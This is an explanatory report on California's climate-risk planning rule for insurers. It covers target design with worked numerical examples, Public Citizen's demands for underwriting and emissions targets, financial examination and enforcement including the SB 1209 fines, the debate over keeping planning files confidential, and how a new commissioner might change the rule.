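The October draft has the most detail on what the record must contain. An insurer has to explain how it chose each target, which metrics it uses and the base period from which it measures progress. It also has to describe its interim checkpoints, its plan for reaching the target, its progress so far and any internal or international standards the target follows.

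Suppose the example insurer holds the $30 million of foothill county bonds and the $80 million of energy and car investments from the earlier examples. An examiner visiting in early 2031 might see this:

| Item | Physical risk | Transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Halve the county's bonds to $15 million by 2040 | Limit the loss from a sudden carbon price to $15 million by 2040 |
| Reason | One fire could hit both the bonds and the policies | $15 million is the cut-off for a material risk |
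| Base period | End of 2027: $30 million | End of 2027: $20 million |
| Metric | Amount the issuers must repay | Loss in the insurer's own stress test |
| Checkpoint | $25 million at the end of 2030 | $18 million at the end of 2030 |
| Progress | $24 million, ahead of plan | $19 million, behind plan |
| Plan | Stop replacing bonds that mature | Replace long-term oil bonds with shorter ones |
| Standard | Internal limit on bonds from one county | Internal limit on losses from one scenario |

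The choice of metric affects what counts as progress. If the insurer measured the county's bonds at market price, a fall in the market would appear to bring it closer to its target even if its holdings hadn't changed. The size of the holdings is a poor measure of transition risk because $60 million of bonds that mature next year may be safer than $40 million of oil shares. A stress test captures that difference, but an insurer could meet the target by choosing a milder scenario, so it should recalculate the base figure whenever it changes the scenario.

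The choice of base period can also overstate progress. Suppose the insurer had $100 million in energy and car companies in 2022 and $80 million by 2027, and wanted to reach $60 million. A 2022 base would show it halfway to its target before it had done anything under the rule, while a 2027 base would show no progress yet.

A distant target date isn't a reason for insurers to postpone planning. Public Citizen called it misguided to assume that transition losses are years or decades away, because a fossil fuel company can damage an insurer's portfolio without becoming insolvent. Its shares will fall if investors lose confidence in its future profits.

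### The dispute over underwriting and emissions targets

Public Citizen argued in both of its letters that targets should cover underwriting and operations as well as investments. It pointed out that physical risk is most visible in the policies insurers sell.

The 2040 fire costs the example insurer $90 million in claims after reinsurance. If the fire cuts the value of the county's bonds by a fifth, halving the insurer's holding beforehand saves $3 million. A life insurer might lose more on its investments than on claims, because it holds large investments for decades and sells no fire insurance. Investment targets alone therefore suit life insurers much better than home insurers.

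A badly designed underwriting target could hurt customers, since the quickest way to reduce wildfire claims is to stop insuring homes near forests. Public Citizen wants targets that make communities safer and discourage insurers from leaving them. It also asked the Department to require insurers to plan 5, 10 and 20 years ahead for how they will keep covering the places and customers they serve now. Alex Martin of Americans for Financial Reform told Hilton that insurers should see themselves as partly responsible for keeping their customers' homes insurable in the long term.

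A promise to stay for 20 years could conflict with solvency if the risk doubled and the insurer couldn't raise its prices. A target for making homes safer would avoid much of that conflict. Suppose 30% of the insurer's 2,000 foothill homes have fire-resistant roofs and cleared brush, which makes them half as likely to burn down as the others. If that share rose to 70% by 2040, a fire that would have destroyed 200 homes would destroy about 153, and claims before reinsurance would fall from $120 million to $92 million. The insurer could measure its progress with the portfolio of mitigation technologies that it already has to keep.

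Public Citizen's other demand, for science-based targets to reduce emissions, is harder to justify in a solvency rule. The group wants the targets to include emissions from the companies an insurer covers or invests in. According to a KPMG paper the group cites, these and other emissions from outside an insurer's own operations make up about 95% of its total. Public Citizen asked in November for milestones consistent with 1.5°C of warming, and in July for a path "well below 2°C". It also wants insurers to move away from high-emission industries instead of buying carbon credits.

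High emissions can indicate that a company faces transition risk, because a carbon price would cost the highest emitters most, but they are only a rough guide. A power company that is closing its coal plants may have good prospects despite high emissions today, while a supplier of parts for gasoline engines may lose its whole market even though it emits little. Even if the example insurer dropped every fossil fuel customer now, its own wildfire losses in 2050 would not noticeably change.

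Because the rule rests on the duty to seek extra capital, an emissions target would be easier to challenge in court than a target for limiting losses. The Department itself blurred this distinction in its June notice, which lists investment in green energy and support for the state's climate goals among the rule's expected benefits.

Public Citizen warned that insurers could greenwash by publishing impressive plans that nobody checks, a concern that applies to any kind of target. It asked for standard reporting and for the Department to validate insurers' claims. An examiner could do part of that validation by asking to see the holdings behind each progress figure.

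### New products and the record of expertise

Under the October draft, an insurer has to describe how it will identify opportunities for new products and analyze them financially, but it doesn't have to sell any. In the June notice, the Department mentions electric vehicles and heavy-duty trucks as growing markets.

A new product should appear in the capital projection as well as in the list of opportunities. Suppose the example insurer expects to collect $10 million a year from insuring electric trucks, with claims at 65% of premium and expenses at 30%. The insurer would make $500,000 on the product in an ordinary year. To keep its current $0.75 of capital for each dollar of premium, it would need another $7.5 million of capital. If a battery defect pushed claims to 150% of premium, it would lose $8 million, or 16 years of ordinary profit from the product.

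The draft also requires an insurer to describe how it will develop the skills to analyze climate and technology risk, and how that analysis affects its view of future capital needs. The insurer must state how much it will rely on its own staff or on outside firms, and name each firm. A small company will probably have to buy most of this work. That is reasonable for a wildfire model, which few insurers could build themselves. But someone on staff should be able to explain the results to an examiner.

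The names could help the Department notice when many insurers rely on the same few firms. If 40 insurers use the same wildfire model and it underestimates the spread of fire between houses, all 40 will hold too little capital.

Even one insurer's figures can change sharply when a supplier updates its model. If a new version raised the example insurer's 2050 wildfire claims by 20%, to $360 million, its own loss would rise from $150 million to $210 million and its ratio after the fire would fall from 200% to 120%. The insurer should record which version it used for each projection, so that an examiner can tell whether a different result reflects a change in the risk or only a change in the model.

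## How the state examines and enforces the planning

An examiner will probably be the first outsider to see the example insurer's projections, and may arrive years after the insurer wrote them. The October 2025 draft from the California Department of Insurance contains no penalties or enforcement powers, so what the state can do after reviewing the projections depends mostly on older examination law.

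### How a financial examination works

The Insurance Code requires the commissioner to examine every licensed insurer at least once every five years and allows an examination at any other time. If an insurer's examination ends in December 2027, just before the proposed deadline for the planning records, the next one might not come until 2032, when its projection for 2030 would cover a year that had already passed.

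The Department's own examiners do most of the examining. They can bring in outside actuaries and other specialists, and the insurer pays for the examination. When a company belongs to a national group, states usually coordinate their examinations, and one state leads. California's examiners might therefore review the small subsidiary of the Illinois insurer as part of an examination led by Illinois.

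Examiners have a right of access to an insurer's books, records and staff, so they can check what the planning file says. If the example insurer's file shows reinsurance paying for wildfire claims between $90 million and $240 million, they can ask for the contract. They can also ask for board minutes to see whether the directors ever discussed the 2050 result. An insurer that refuses a reasonable request risks its license. If it refuses to open its books, the commissioner can also ask a court for control of the company.

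US examiners follow the method in the NAIC's handbook for financial examinations. They identify a risk, judge how large it would be if the company did nothing, test what the company does to reduce it, and concentrate on what remains. For the example insurer's 2040 wildfire, the loss before reinsurance is $240 million, or 80% of capital. Reinsurance cuts it to $90 million. An examiner would therefore spend most of the time on the reinsurance contract and on what the insurer would do if it couldn't renew.

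The Department expects to spend roughly 30 extra hours on each examination, which is enough time to read a file and question its main assumptions but not to rebuild a wildfire model.

At the end of an examination, the examiners write a report. Under the NAIC's model examination law, which California's law closely follows, the insurer has up to 30 days to respond. The commissioner then adopts the report, sends it back for more work or calls a hearing. If the report shows that the insurer broke a law or regulation, the commissioner can order the insurer to fix the violation.

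The Department publishes finished examination reports, but examiners usually report less serious weaknesses in a confidential letter to the company's management. A vague climate scenario would probably go in the letter, so customers would not hear about it.

### Regular filing or records kept ready

Announcements of the rule suggest that insurers will routinely report to the California Department of Insurance. The Department wrote in its June 2026 press release that insurers "must provide regular information to the Department". Insurance Journal reported that the final rule requires insurers to give the Department information on how they are preparing for long-term risks.

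The legal documents describe a narrower duty. Under the October draft, insurers "assemble and make available to examiners" their analysis. According to the June notice in the California Office of Administrative Law's register, they provide it "during the confidential financial exam". Neither document sets a filing date, a form or an interval between filings. Examinations take place once every four or five years, so insurers would hand over the information regularly in a sense, but much less often than most readers of the press release would assume.

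Public Citizen called the draft ambiguous on this point and asked for annual reports. The Department could have added them after June, although a new yearly filing would have been a substantial addition after the comment period.

The final rule therefore most likely requires insurers to keep the records ready and provide them when examined. Insurers should still search the final text for words such as "submit" and "annually", because a yearly filing would need ongoing staff time.

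Insurers don't have to submit their files to the state, but they can't count on having five years before examiners see them. The commissioner can examine a company at any time, so after a bad fire season the Department could request the files of every home insurer based in the state. A file written in 2027 and never updated would contain old customer numbers and an expired reinsurance contract.

### Responses to a weak file or a worrying result

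An insurer with no file at all is violating the regulation, and the commissioner can order it to produce one. An insurer with a thorough file and alarming numbers has done what the rule asks. For the example insurer, the Department's options would look roughly like this:

| What examiners find | What the Department can do |
|---|---|
| No planning file | Order the insurer to comply |
| A file that the insurer refuses to hand over | Act against its license, or ask a court for control of the company |
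| A wildfire scenario without dollar figures | Criticize it in the management letter, ask for figures and check again later |
| A ratio of 400% today, but 107% after three losses in 2050 | Question managers, monitor the company more closely and examine it sooner |
| A ratio of 190% today | Require a recovery plan under the capital rules |
| A company whose present condition endangers policyholders | Order it to raise capital or sell fewer policies |

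The October draft does not give the Department the power to require more capital because of a projection, and the June notice does not mention such a power. The risk-based capital (RBC) rules apply to the ratio an insurer reports, regardless of what the insurer projects for 2050.

The power in the last row comes from another part of insurance law. The NAIC accredits a state only if it has authority over companies in "hazardous" financial condition. Under the NAIC's model regulation, a commissioner can order such a company to increase its capital, and poor examination findings can help show that a company is in that condition. But it would be hard for a commissioner to show that an insurer with a ratio of 400% is in hazardous condition because of a fire that may happen in 24 years.

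The Department might also try to rely on section 739.2(d), the duty to seek extra capital. Suppose the example insurer's file shows that three losses in 2040 would bring its ratio to 187%, and its managers respond by paying out all its profit as dividends. The Department could argue, citing the company's own records, that it is no longer seeking to hold extra capital. The insurer would reply that the section sets no amount and that the company already holds twice the capital at which the first action level begins, and it would probably have the better argument.

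Informal pressure may work better. Insurers in holding company groups generally need the commissioner's approval for unusually large dividends, and an analysis that shows a future shortfall gives the Department a reason to ask questions before approving one. Public Citizen's warning that the analysis could affect required capital is plausible if it refers to this kind of pressure.

### Fines under SB 1209

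Starting January 1, 2027, a new state law, SB 1209, lets the Department fine insurers that miss a deadline to correct problems found in an examination, according to Alin's *California Insurance Law Holds Insurers Accountable for Exam Violations* (2026). Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, and the Department must go through a formal hearing to impose them.

The law's author, state senator Ben Allen, represents Pacific Palisades, which burned in the January 2025 fires. After those fires, many customers complained about the FAIR Plan. The Department examined the plan and found that it had carried out fewer than half of the actions recommended in a 2022 examination report.

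It is unclear whether SB 1209 applies to the planning rule. Alin describes it as a response to market conduct examinations, which look at matters such as whether an insurer handles claims fairly. Insurers will instead show their planning files in financial examinations, but the Department relies on the same article of the Insurance Code for both kinds of examination. The answer may therefore depend on whether SB 1209 refers to that whole article or only to market conduct. Insurers can't rule out a fine without checking the wording.

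Even if the law applies, the fines are small for most insurers above the $50 million threshold. Suppose examiners give the example insurer six months to fix five gaps in its file, and it fixes none. If each gap counts as one violation, the maximum fine is $100,000, or 0.03% of its capital. If a proper analysis would cost a smaller company $71,000, as in the earlier estimate, it might save money by paying three fines of $20,000 instead.

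The law also penalizes insurers only for failing to correct a problem. An insurer that writes a poor plan in 2027, is told so by examiners in 2031 and improves it in time would owe no fine, even though it went four years without a useful plan. Most companies would probably worry more about a finding in a public report, or a commissioner's order, than about the fine.

### Signs of a weak file

With about 30 hours per company, examiners will need to recognize weak files quickly. An insurer can make the same check before they arrive:

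- **Generic wording.** "Climate change may affect our business" could describe any insurer. The example insurer's wildfire entry names the county, the number of homes and the cost of rebuilding them.
- **No figures.** Each material risk needs at least a loss before and after reinsurance, and the capital ratio that would result.
- **Excluded risks without reasons.** An examiner can't tell whether the insurer considered such a risk or forgot it.
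- **Scenarios that never threaten capital.** A fire that costs the example insurer $20 million leaves its ratio at 373% and tells managers little. They learn more from a reverse stress test.
- **No resulting decision.** The 2050 wildfire test should lead someone to decide whether to buy another $60 million of reinsurance, even if the decision is to wait.

An insurer that shows these signs may still be safe. A malpractice insurer, for example, may honestly find no climate scenario that threatens its capital. An impressive file is weak evidence of good planning, because a consultant can sell nearly the same document to ten insurers. An examiner could check whether the insurer understands its own file by asking a manager to explain one of the numbers without the consultant present.

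Generic wording will probably be common, judging by the May 2026 Ceres review of climate disclosures, in which under 11% of the data points were detailed enough to support decisions.

Planning files will also consist mostly of plans and targets. According to Mixides, insurers' reporting of these got worse over time, even as their data on past years improved.

Ceres campaigns for better disclosure, so it may set a high standard. It also had only public reports to judge, which companies write cautiously, whereas an examiner can ask an insurer what a vague sentence means. Steven Rothstein, Ceres's chief program officer, expects the planning rule to make insurers "translate risk metrics into concrete strategies". Whether they do will depend largely on how often examiners send vague filings back.

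### Confidential or public files

The main argument for keeping the files confidential is that insurers will be more candid. The example insurer's file shows that a fire and two other losses in 2050 would leave its ratio at 107%. The scenario is deliberately harsh, but a competitor's agent could present it to customers as a forecast. If managers expected the Department to publish the result, they would have good reason to test a smaller fire.

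The file also contains commercially valuable information. Competitors would learn the three counties where the insurer plans to limit new policies, and reinsurers would learn how badly it needs more cover before 2040, so they could charge more for that cover.

California law already protects similar records. The commissioner must keep confidential any part of the RBC reports and recovery plans that isn't in a public annual statement, as well as the working papers of an examination. For ORSA documents, the Insurance Code requires the NAIC or an outside consultant to agree in writing to keep them confidential, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The agreement must cover how the NAIC shares them with other states where the group has insurers. Regulators can therefore compare companies while keeping their records confidential.

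Public Citizen wanted the planning material to be public. It argued that publication would help commissioners in other states write matching rules, which would reduce the work for insurers, and would let the public see whether a company was making progress toward its targets. Its July 2026 letter concentrates on what insurers should have to analyze and has no section on publication.

The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law made a more detailed case, pointing out that the Department has published sensitive information about insurers before. Under a 2016 initiative, the Department put insurers' fossil fuel holdings in a public database searchable by company name.

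The Center also cited research on how companies respond to disclosure rules. Jean-Stéphane Mésonnier and Benoît Nguyen found that institutional investors in France cut their holdings of fossil fuel securities by 32% after the country required them to report their climate risks. Sorabh Tomar found that US industrial sites required to report their greenhouse gas emissions reduced them by 7.9% relative to sites that didn't have to. These studies are good evidence that companies react to publicity, but neither measured whether insurers became better able to pay claims.

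Publicity can also make companies behave worse, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law acknowledged. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, most heart surgeons in Pennsylvania reported being more reluctant to operate on the sickest patients, because a death would hurt their score. If the public judged home insurers on their projected wildfire losses, they could respond similarly by dropping the homes most likely to burn, since that would be the quickest way to improve.

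The Center cites as a success the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County restaurants have had to post in their windows since 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%, though later researchers questioned their methods. A diner can understand a letter grade, but very few homeowners could interpret an RBC ratio for 2050. Publishing these ratios might also frighten customers of the insurers that tested themselves most honestly.

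The Center recommended tailoring disclosure to protect sensitive business information, so the Department could compromise by publishing combined results without company names, as the Bank of England did. If it had every insurer model the same large fire, it could report how many would fall below 200%.

Publishing individual files would be harder. A commissioner's regulation can't override the law that makes examination papers confidential, so the Department would probably need to create a separate public report, and might need the Legislature's help.

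### What the next commissioner could change

Jane Kim beat Ben Allen, who wrote SB 1209, in the November 2026 election for insurance commissioner. She will replace Ricardo Lara, who has reached his term limit. She plans to review Lara's insurance reforms, according to Jergler, but it is unclear whether the planning rule is among them.

The best-known of those reforms is the Sustainable Insurance Strategy, a set of measures meant to get insurers to sell more policies in areas at risk of wildfire. The California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara issues landmark regulation to expand insurance access for Californians* (2024) describes a December 2024 regulation as the strategy's "final major step". The Department released the first draft of the planning rule ten months later, so a review limited to the strategy would not cover the planning rule.

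Kim's platform makes repeal seem unlikely. Jergler reports that she campaigned for more transparency from insurers and for investment in safer homes and communities. Annual filings or some public reporting would fit that platform better than repeal. This is a guess from her general views, as she does not appear to have taken a public position on the rule.

Kim's main proposal could affect insurers' projections more than any amendment. She wants a public program to insure existing homes against wildfire, with mandatory participation, while private insurers continue to sell other home coverage. Wildfire premiums would go into a publicly managed fund of $3 billion to $6 billion, according to Ding (2026), in *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance*.

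If the program took over all of the example insurer's wildfire claims, the insurer's combined loss from the three events in 2040 would fall from $160 million to $70 million. Its ratio afterward would be 307% instead of 187%, but it would also lose the wildfire part of its premium. State lawmakers and the governor would have to support the program, so an insurer writing its file in 2027 should include it only as an alternative scenario.

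To amend or repeal a regulation already in force, a California agency normally has to follow the same steps as for a new one, including at least 45 days for comments, so Kim can't cancel one just by announcing it. Lara's planning rule took less than five months from the June notice to his announcement that it was final. At that pace, a repeal that Kim started in January 2027 could be ready for the office's review by June, well before the proposed deadline of January 1, 2028. Insurers would see the notice months before a repeal, so they would have no reason to stop work because of a rumor.

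She could drop the rule more easily if the office were still reviewing it when her term began, because an agency can withdraw a regulation before the review ends. If the office rejected the rule, she could decide whether to correct and resubmit it. A rulemaking notice is valid for at most a year, so reviving an abandoned rule after June 12, 2027 would probably require a new notice and another round of comments.

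Kim could also make the rule stricter or weaker in practice, without amending it, by deciding how closely examiners read the files. Doubling the review time from 30 hours to 60 would cost about another $81,000 a year, based on the Department's estimate of staff costs. She couldn't impose a new annual filing on all insurers just by writing to them, because California agencies may not enforce general rules that they haven't formally adopted.
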